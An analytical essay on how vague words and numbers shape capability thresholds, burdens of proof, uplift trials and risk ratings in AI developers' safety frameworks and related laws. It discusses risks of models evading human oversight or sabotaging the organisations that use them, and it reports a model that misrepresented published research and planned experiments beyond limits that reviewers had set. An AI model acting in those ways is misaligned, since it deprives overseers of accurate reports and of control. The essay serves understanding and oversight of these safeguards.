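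Meta defines its main phrase, to "substantially contribute", as to be "a material factor" in an outcome. This is a near-synonym, much like the FASB's definition of "probable" as "likely". Until April 2026, Meta's main test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which a single alternative route to the same weapon would disprove. The new test should cover more models, but it is more open to interpretation because contribution is a matter of degree. In the same revision, Meta softened the consequence of a high rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

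Google's biological threshold comes closest to a rule about likelihood. It covers models that give people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm normally means the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the attack would kill 100,000 people. The additional expected harm is 0.1% of 100,000, or 100 deaths a year. A reader who applies the formula would ask whether 100 deaths a year is "severe". Another might take "severe scale" to describe the attack itself, so any increase in its probability would count.

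Anthropic describes the required ability in more detail for novel weapons. The threshold covers models that can "functionally substitute" for one of a small number of world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit. In footnotes, Anthropic explains that such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, that "small number" means something like hundreds, and that the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Two readers would probably agree on whether a team is well-resourced, but they could still disagree about whether a model that gives the right advice 80% of the time is a substitute for a specialist.

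### Compared with what

OpenAI measures biological assistance against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, and Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI. Meta also assumes a baseline without frontier AI in its cyber scenarios, but the control group in its definition of an uplift study has textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Anthropic gives no baseline in its threshold for known weapons.

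The choice of baseline can matter more than the adjective used to describe the uplift. Suppose volunteers score 20% with the tools of 2021, 30% with today's internet and existing AI models, and 35% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 15 percentage points against the older baseline but only 5 against the newer one. If a developer compared each model only with the one before, it could release three models that each added 5 points and never find a large effect, even though together they added 15.

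A fixed baseline avoids this, but it gets harder to reproduce every year. Researchers cannot easily restrict a control group recruited in 2026 to the internet as it was in 2021. A fixed baseline may also overstate how much a release adds to the danger, because an attacker who can already use a similar model gains little from another one.

Google and OpenAI deal with that objection later, when they decide which safeguards a model needs. Google considers whether other public models have similar capabilities and weaker protections. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a comparable model without comparable safeguards. It must then announce the change, keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's, and judge that the change does not "meaningfully increase" overall risk. So even when the threshold has a fixed baseline,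 staff still have to interpret an effect-size word like "meaningfully" in light of the models already on the market.

### How sure the developer has to be

Evidence-standard words determine whether a model crosses a threshold when the tests are inconclusive. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If the threshold applies to models that have the ability, they would probably say this one falls short. If it applies whenever they "cannot rule out" the ability, the same 10% might be enough.

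A model reaches one of Google's thresholds for evading human oversight if Google "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, it would significantly undermine human control. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) also uses the phrase for Astra's cyber capabilities. Neither company gives a probability below which it considers something ruled out. Accountants have a similar problem when deciding whether a loss is "remote", and in the surveys the average probability they gave for that word ranged from about 8% to 16%.

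The research on likelihood words applies more directly to Google's decisions about models that have reached the oversight threshold. Google can accept the risk if it judges a model "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. In Budescu and colleagues' experiment, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33% when no number accompanied the phrase. Google's specialists presumably mean a much lower probability, but an outside reader can't tell from the framework how much lower.

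Anthropic combines all three kinds of word in one standard. For known weapons, it recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. If a model raises someone's chance of causing such harm from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, the chance triples but rises by only 0.002 percentage points. Readers who agree on both probabilities could therefore disagree about whether the increase is significant.

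Anthropic warns that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be "very different from another's", and suggests that third parties should eventually judge whether safety arguments are adequate. For now, a senior employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". Anthropic recommends the "strong argument" standard for the whole industry, but does not promise to meet it if its competitors don't. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that being honest about such constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. It also notes that Anthropic's new reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

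OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, decides whether it is confident that they do. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this version of the framework clearly better than the previous one but "underspecified". It says the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

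### When the sentence itself is unclear

Readers can also disagree about how the parts of a rule fit together. In the risk column for its "High" cyber threshold, OpenAI says a model could bypass its controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires protections against a misaligned model, one that causes harm of its own accord, before large-scale internal use. That column doesn't mention autonomy, so readers could disagree about whether a model without it needs those protections.

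One reader could conclude that every model with High cyber capability needs these protections, and another that only models with long-range autonomy do, since the risk depends on it. Elsewhere, OpenAI requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High or Critical in any category, which favours the first reading. But that passage concerns a report and appears in the row on long-range autonomy. Defining "High" with a number would not settle the disagreement, because both readers could agree that the model is High.

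### Where the frameworks use numbers

Meta gives the most numerical cut-offs of the four, with some for each of its three risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. For cyber risk, Meta's evaluators first give a model simple hacking puzzles, each with a single target and few defences. They score it by pass@10, the chance that it solves a puzzle at least once in ten attempts. If the model scores below 75% in every category of puzzle, Meta rates its risk "moderate or lower". Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates the risk "high" and holds back the release until it has run harder tests.

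Two evaluators with the same results would give the same provisional rating, which none of the biological thresholds guarantees. But the strictness of the cut-off depends on the number of attempts. If every puzzle were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model would need to succeed on only about 13% of single attempts to reach 75% in ten, since 1 − 0.87¹⁰ is about 0.75. Someone who overlooked the "@10" would think the threshold allowed a much more capable model than it does.

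The harder tests still rely on some vague words. Meta gives the example of a model that produces working code to exploit a "critical" flaw in "popular" software. Meta defines both words by whether an attack would "plausibly" cause widespread casualties or "significant" financial loss.

For biology, Meta gives numbers for its safeguards but not for the capability itself. As an example, it would accept a model that refuses or responds safely to at least 80% of the requests in a test on biological weapons, and to at least 40% when the tester uses known tricks to get around the safeguards. Meta says it may raise these figures where the risk is greater. Because Meta published the figures, readers can argue that 40% is too low, which would be harder if it had written only "reliable refusal".

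Numbers are also common in the thresholds for AI systems that do AI research:

| Developer | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All its research scientists and engineers, at a cost "within a factor of 5" | Twice the rate of progress |
| OpenAI | A "superhuman" research agent | A new generation in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google | Any of its teams working on AI capabilities, at "approximately comparable" cost | "Substantially accelerating" |
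| Meta | Tasks representative of a senior research engineer's work | New benchmarks mastered within six months, in several fields |

Suppose Anthropic's research staff cost $200 million a year and AI systems could do all their work for $600 million, or three times as much. That falls within Anthropic's factor of five. Google's staff would have to decide whether three times the cost is "approximately comparable", and many would probably say no. Anthropic defines "competitive" with a number, but people could still disagree about whether the systems do all the work.

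The developers also differ over how much acceleration is too much. If an advance that took 20 weeks in 2024 now takes 10, the pace of progress has doubled, which is the rate in Anthropic's test. OpenAI's test would require the same advance to take 4 weeks. Under Google's wording, staff would have to decide whether a doubling is "substantial".

Numbers can also become obsolete. Until October 2024, Anthropic specified some of its tests in advance and required a sixfold safety margin between the models it had tested and the danger level. It dropped both, arguing that fixed tests could miss new risks or turn out to be too cautious, and that nobody could yet predict the right margin with confidence. This is a reasonable argument against fixing a test years ahead, but a weaker one against stating how large an effect the test should detect.

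### The doubling that needed explaining

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, defined its AI research threshold numerically, as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". According to Anthropic (2026), readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI systems improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, released in April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate at which AI systems improve.

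The two readings can differ widely, because progress also depends on other inputs, such as computing power. If progress rises with the square root of researchers' productivity, for example, doubling productivity would speed up progress by only about 41%, and productivity would have to quadruple for progress to double. Someone using the productivity reading would therefore announce that a model had crossed the threshold long before someone using the progress reading.

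Anthropic now gives a worked example of doubling the rate of improvement. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined improvement is ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so the improvement would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Without the example, a reader might have doubled nine and expected an 18-fold improvement.

In July, Anthropic dealt with a further problem in version 3.4. Suppose progress has normally been ninefold a year and would have slowed to threefold this year, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. A ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, so AI has doubled the rate compared with what would have happened otherwise, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold. Progress must now be double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained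 rate seen without significant help from AI. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The numerical threshold still depends on vague words. It must be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automated research, and the trend must seem "likely" to lead to even greater acceleration. A model that crosses this threshold counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic must then obtain an external review if it removes important information from its published risk report.

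These revisions also show an advantage of stating a number. Readers noticed the two meanings of "doubling" within about five weeks of publication because they could work out what each one implied. "Dramatic acceleration" alone would have allowed both meanings and many more, so readers would have had no obvious error to report.

### What the laws fix

Laws now require some developers to have a safety framework, and these laws also set numerical thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including expert-level help with a biological weapon. The act covers models trained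 with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework.

California's harm thresholds are far lower than OpenAI's. OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 200 people would count as catastrophic in California but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, for dangers such as threats to human existence, and addresses the statutory definition in separate documents.

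OpenAI (2026) also wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit California's act and the European Union's Code of Practice. It has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as for cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI still describes the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach.

The EU published the Code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They decide where to set those tiers. The Code's description of biological risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers, and Anthropic's threshold also uses "significantly" to describe the size of an effect. The AI Act presumes that a model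 poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure.

Under both sets of rules, the numbers mostly determine which models and companies are covered and, in California, how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Neither set gives a number for how much a model must help an attacker, or for how probable the harm must be before a risk is "material".

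## How do developers decide that a model has not crossed a threshold?

Developers rarely know for certain whether a model can do what a capability threshold describes. When the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof determines whether they add safeguards.

Developers have used at least four wordings for this test, and each treats doubtful cases differently. The table shows whether a model would get the extra safeguards under each wording, for three probabilities that it has the ability.

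| Wording | 2% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards if the model "crosses" the threshold | No | No | No |
| Safeguards unless the model is "unlikely to reach" it | No | Probably not | Depends on the reader |
| Safeguards if the developer "cannot rule out" that it does | Depends on the reader | Yes | Yes |
| "We treat the model as" having crossed it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first row assumes that staff take "crosses" to mean that the model more likely than not has the ability. In the second row, a 40% chance counts as "unlikely" on the US intelligence scale but not on the IPCC's. In the third, readers could disagree about whether 2% is low enough to count as ruled out. With the last wording, the developer doesn't have to estimate a probability, because it has decided to apply the safeguards either way.

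The best place for the line depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *C* be the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and *M* the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model without them. If the chance that the model is dangerous is *p*, safeguards are worth having when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or when

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *M*).

At a 20% probability, safeguards are worthwhile if *M* is more than four times *C*. If *M* is 99 times *C*, they are worthwhile at any probability above 1%. "Cannot rule out" therefore suits dangers that are much worse than a delayed release, while "crosses" implies that the two mistakes are about equally bad.

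### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of showing safety

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that a model was "unlikely to reach" a threshold, even allowing for foreseeable improvements after training. If it could not, the company promised to "act as though" the model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic required more than a judgment that the model was "unlikely" to have the ability. It also required "strong evidence" that the model lacked the necessary skills, a compelling case that its staff had considered the most important threats, and tests in which skilled people tried to get the most out of the model with its safety training removed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the case was good enough. A model with a 20% chance of having the ability might count as "unlikely" to have it and still fail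 for lack of strong evidence.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for significantly helping people with a basic technical background to make weapons. Although it had not concluded that Opus 4 could do this, it applied the safeguards for a model that could, including filters on dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model's files. Anthropic had anticipated such cases in a footnote to the policy, warning that for "a substantial period" it might be unable to show that a model was close to a threshold but also unable to rule out that the model had reached it.

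In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described the model's position on a capability threshold in three ways. In the summary, Anthropic judged that the model "has" the relevant capabilities. Later it wrote that they "may cross" the threshold, and that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether any model did. It also wrote that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as having them. The safeguards are the same under all three descriptions, but someone who read only the summary would think that Anthropic had settled the question.

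### How an uplift trial becomes a yes or no

The threshold that Anthropic could not rule out for Opus 4 concerns how much a model helps people with little training, so a randomised trial is the most direct way to test it. Evaluators randomly assign volunteers to work with or without a model and compare how many succeed. The result is an estimate of the difference with an interval around it, and someone then has to decide from this whether the model has crossed the threshold.

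*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to work on biology tasks such as growing cells. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety filters switched off.

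The main measure was whether a volunteer completed a core sequence of three tasks. Of the 77 volunteers with models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), where 1 would mean that the models made no difference.

The interval contains 1, so the trial did not show that models help, but it also did not rule out that they double a novice's chance of success, since the interval includes 2. If the success rate without a model is 6.6%, the interval corresponds to a success rate of about 1.6% to 17% with one.

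Suppose a framework counted uplift as significant once it multiplied the success rate by some stated amount. The trial would give these answers:

| Smallest ratio that counts as significant | Did the trial show it? | Did the trial rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | No | No |
| 2 | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes |

Two developers can read the same trial correctly and still decide differently. One that adds safeguards only for proven uplift would add none in any row, while one that adds them unless it can rule out significant uplift would add them in the first two rows. Both would also need to know the smallest ratio that counts as significant, which none of the biological thresholds specifies.

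The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A larger trial would have narrowed the interval, but it would have been expensive. If 6.6% of people succeeded with or without models, a standard approximation suggests that researchers would need about 460 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling.

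The burden of proof therefore affects how much testing a developer wants to do. A developer that needs safeguards only if a trial proves uplift benefits from running a small trial, which will probably not prove it, while one that needs safeguards unless it can rule uplift out has a reason to pay for a large trial. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and nobody has measured whether developers choose trial sizes this way.

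Evaluators can also reach different answers by choosing different outcomes. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 68.8% of the people with models grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of those without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that they helped at all. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

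Tasks on a computer gave a much clearer result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The whole interval is above 2, so the result shows uplift even if only a doubling counts. The novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. But people who can answer questions accurately may still fail in a laboratory for lack of practical skill. A developer that relied on the computer tasks would probably call the uplift significant, while one that relied on the laboratory trial could say that nobody had shown any.

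Both results are about models that are less capable than newer ones. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because people will get better at using models.

### Mythos 5 and the novel-weapons threshold

By 2026, the harder decision at Anthropic was about CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, which depends on whether a model can replace rare specialists. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 placed the model "near the border" and concluded that it had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

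The evidence Anthropic considered strongest that the model had crossed the threshold came from an exercise in protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to produce a plan. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

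This was a demanding comparison, because the specialists had the model too. If generalists with the model can match specialists with it, they should at least match specialists without it, which is closer to the comparison in the threshold. But there were only six pairs, and if all had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by luck one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). The result would be unsurprising if the model had erased the specialists' advantage, but it could also have occurred if they had kept a moderate one.

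Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was still below the threshold because the model rarely came up with ideas that reviewers considered new and showed poor strategic judgement, for example by carrying out plans in which it had identified flaws. Anthropic also gave less weight to good results in short tests because, in its experience, models do worse in real work. Anthropic could not check whether the model's biological designs would work. An untested design is not proof of ability if the standard is that a model "crosses" the threshold, but it is a reason for safeguards if the standard is that the developer "cannot rule out" a crossing.

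Some of the trials for Mythos 5 were too small to settle much by themselves. In one on chemical risks, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports that the model gave "significant uplift" over the internet-only group. The experts graded the plans on a scale, but a pass-or-fail example shows the difficulty with so few participants. If five of the seven chemists with the model had passed and none of the other three had, a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. Anthropic's "significant" probably refers to the size of the help rather than to statistical significance.

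Although Anthropic's formal determination was "does not cross", the company restricted the model's use as though it could not rule the ability out. It released the same underlying model as Fable 5, for general use with new filters that block advanced biology research, and as Mythos 5, for a small number of vetted partners. When a filter stops a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older model answers instead.

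Those restrictions also affected legitimate researchers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but kept blocking work such as virology and toxicology that could also help an attacker. Blocking legitimate research is the cost *C* in the formula, and a developer can lower it by making its filters more precise or by removing them.

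The determination might have gone the other way under Anthropic's 2025 policy. That policy required a case that the threshold was "sufficiently far away", which is hard to make for a model near the border, although a footnote allowed for models "just barely below" a threshold. The threshold was also different, covering models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes, for instance by greatly speeding up their work. In June 2026, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success". That nearly meets the old description, but a model can speed up a team of experts without replacing any of them.

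The wording kept changing in 2026. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. But Anthropic described the threshold in nearly identical words for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, so readers can compare those two determinations directly.

### Mythos 5.1 and the outside review

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic determined "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 "does not cross" the novel-weapons threshold, and it kept the expanded biology safeguards. The model did slightly better overall than Mythos 5 on the company's tests but had the same two main weaknesses. Reviewers also found that it sometimes misrepresented published research and that it planned experiments without regard to the limits they had set.

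When Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with two specialist pairs and three generalist pairs, the specialists scored marginally higher, reversing the direction of the June result. However, the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist pair beat one of the specialist pairs on every measure. Since Mythos 5.1 is a somewhat stronger model, the change from June more likely reflects the small number of teams than any loss of ability.

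Experts tried to get dangerous help from the model and rated its uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model was about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic notes that no expert has yet given any of its models a 4, which supports its conclusion because the threshold is about replacing world-leading specialists. But the chemists' ratings differed by about three points on a five-point scale, even though each score had a written definition. They may have tried different scenarios, got different amounts of help from the model, or interpreted the scale differently, and three people are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

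Outside reviewers who assessed the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but they were concerned that the determination depended too heavily on the subjective views of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. They also suspected that one automated test, on designing biological sequences, underestimated the model because it had fewer resources than the people it was competing against. More resources could have raised the model's score but probably would not have changed the determination, because Anthropic already considered the model a match for the best people who had taken that test, and it treats such tests as necessary but not sufficient evidence.

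The reviewers objected most strongly to the lack of an independent assessment of the chemical and biological evidence before release. Outside specialists helped with the testing, including the crop exercise, but rating a model's answers is different from judging whether all the evidence together shows that the model has crossed the threshold. For the threshold on automated AI research, Anthropic reported that its conclusion was consistent with findings from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The reviewers wanted a similar outside check for biology, by an assessor who could see the unpublished data and ask follow-up questions.

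Their agreement with Anthropic is only somewhat reassuring, because they relied on evidence that Anthropic had selected and published. Their wording was also weaker, since "unlikely" to cross allows for a chance of perhaps 20%, while "does not cross" sounds like a settled fact until the reader reaches the sentence about uncertainty.

Anthropic also released its next model in two versions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), the general version has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

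### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI changed its wording on Critical cyber capability twice in about eight weeks, as one model succeeded another and the evidence grew. In July 2026, OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it was "treating" its three new models as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. It said that none of them reached Critical because, in tests, they could not carry out attacks on well-protected targets from start to finish without human help. OpenAI used cautious wording for the lower threshold and a plain denial for the higher one.

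On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold. Its staff had concluded this the night before, from a few days of test results and expert assessments. A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

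OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements before it had a firm answer. It also began monitoring the model for dangerous actions wherever it was working as an agent. Under a "crosses" rule, the company could have waited for proof. If staff had put the chance at 20% that night, there would have been an 80% chance that the early controls were unnecessary, but they would have been in place while the company looked for more evidence.

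By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra "meets" the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

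This evidence is much more direct than what Anthropic had for biology, but OpenAI still had to interpret it. The threshold refers to "many" systems, and the published account describes successful attacks on only a few, so staff had to judge whether those successes showed a general ability. A strict reader could have waited for more examples, although that would have been odd when the model had just broken into a protected computer.

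OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It then judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model at the Critical level. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to "meets", while Anthropic still had doubts about its threshold for known weapons 16 months after Opus 4. The main reason is probably that attacks on software are easier to test than biological weapons. A developer can try an attack on real software in an isolated computer and see whether it works, but it cannot let volunteers try to build a biological weapon. It has to rely on harmless substitutes and expert opinion, so "cannot rule out" may remain the most accurate answer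 for years.

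## What do "very low" and "low" risk mean, and can outsiders check them?

Anthropic decides whether its models cross thresholds, and it also rates the risk that remains after safeguards and publishes the ratings. Between October 2025 and August 2026 it rated one risk at least five times, first calling it sabotage and later misalignment. The risk is that an AI model with wide access inside an organisation, such as an AI developer, will tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

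| Date | Main models covered | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | "very low, but not completely negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | "low" |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | "low" |

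The first rating comes from a pilot report by Anthropic (2025), and the April rating comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). In June, Anthropic wrote that its assessment "remains that risk is low", although its previous rating had been "very low". Yet Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in August.

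The confusion arises because Anthropic uses "low" in two ways. In its February report, Anthropic also rated three other dangers: automated research ("very low"), known chemical and biological weapons ("very low but not negligible") and novel ones ("low risk, but with substantial uncertainty"). Below the table of ratings, it wrote that risks were "low" for all four. "Low" can mean either the step above "very low" or a range that includes "very low". Someone who read only the June sentence could not tell which Anthropic meant.

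### Ratings without percentages

Anthropic attaches no percentage to any of these ratings. It explained in the pilot report that its staff did not understand the possible routes to disaster well enough to agree on "a precise probabilistic estimate of risk". In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reviewed the August report and thought "very low", "low" and "medium" had no strict definitions.

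The February report gives a number for the size of the harm. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could greatly raise the chance of a global catastrophe, for example by half or more, which would raise a 2% chance to at least 3%. This helps readers understand what harm the rating covers, but not how probable that harm is when the risk is rated "very low".

In August, Anthropic broke the risk down further. It defined risk as the total expected harm from misaligned behaviour after safeguards, and split each part of that total into the chance that the problem exists, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. But it mostly described these factors in words too, calling one kind of hidden misalignment "very unlikely" and judging its harm "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

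Readers who interpret each phrase a little differently can get very different risk estimates when they multiply the probabilities. Suppose one reader takes a "very unlikely" problem to have a 2% chance of existing and a "somewhat likely" mitigation to have a 70% chance of working. The chance that the problem exists and goes unmitigated is then 2% × 30%, or 0.6%. Another reader who takes the phrases as 15% and 55% gets 15% × 45%, or about 6.8%, more than ten times as high.

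### What the change to "low" tells a reader

According to Axios, Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its misalignment rating. Some of that summer's incidents happened in Anthropic's own tests. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, the earliest of these happened in April 2026 and nobody noticed it for about three months. Anthropic began checking its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The delay matters for the rating because much of Anthropic's case for low risk depends on its staff noticing serious misbehaviour.

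According to the report, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. Lower confidence is a legitimate reason for a higher rating. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if the arguments are sound and 5% if they are flawed. Someone who is 90% sure the arguments are sound should put the overall risk at 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%. If her confidence falls to 80%, the overall risk rises to 1.08%, even though her estimates for the two cases haven't changed.

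Readers can therefore tell from the change which way Anthropic's judgement moved, once it had taken its own doubts into account, but not how far. If "low" began at 1%, the risk could have gone from 0.9% to 1.1% or from 0.01% to 5%. A change within one category can also be larger than a change between two. In April, Anthropic said the risk had risen but kept the words "very low", and readers cannot tell whether that rise was smaller than the one in August.

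Even the direction of a change in risk is hard to interpret when Anthropic revises an old rating. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that filters against help with biological weapons were not running on those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. In August, according to thezvi, Anthropic reclassified the February risk as "low" instead of "very low". Anyone comparing the two published reports would see a rise in the weapons risk, but part of the change was in what the company knew about its own safeguards.

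Mowshowitz thinks even "low" is too favourable. He calls "very low" a misleading claim at best and leans towards "medium" for misalignment. Without agreed definitions, he and Anthropic could disagree about the danger, the meaning of the words, or both. However, one of his objections doesn't depend on how the terms are defined. Anthropic separately rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and since that risk is part of the total, the total cannot be "very low".

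### A survey that could not support "very low"

The best documented failure of a likelihood word in these reports is Anthropic's February 2026 rating of the risk from automated research as "very low". The risk is that AI systems speed up research so much that they upset the balance of power between countries or produce dangerous technology before anyone can control it. Claude Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the relevant tests that they could no longer be used to measure its limits. In a note that month, Anthropic conceded that ruling out that the model had crossed its research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

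Anthropic's assessment relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the survey could not establish that the dangerous abilities were very unlikely.

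An employee who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as one who put it at 45%. If all 16 ticked it, their average belief could be anything from 0% to just under 50%. Asking 1,000 employees would not have narrowed that range, because the form did not distinguish between estimates below 50%.

Anthropic's argument had further steps that lower the risk. A model that cannot replace a junior researcher presumably cannot automate a whole field, and even full automation would not necessarily lead to catastrophe. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the model can replace the junior researcher, a 10% chance that it can then automate the field, and a 10% chance that this leads to catastrophe. The overall risk is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.4%, which many people would call very low. But the two 10% figures account for most of the reduction, and the key survey question covered neither.

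METR also doubted that full automation was the right test. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose only the overall direction, progress could still speed up enormously. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields without arguing that AI would automate it first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted Anthropic to make the argument.

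### The five employees who answered differently

At first, 11 of the 16 employees chose the lowest answer. Anthropic messaged the other five directly and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its report stated that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

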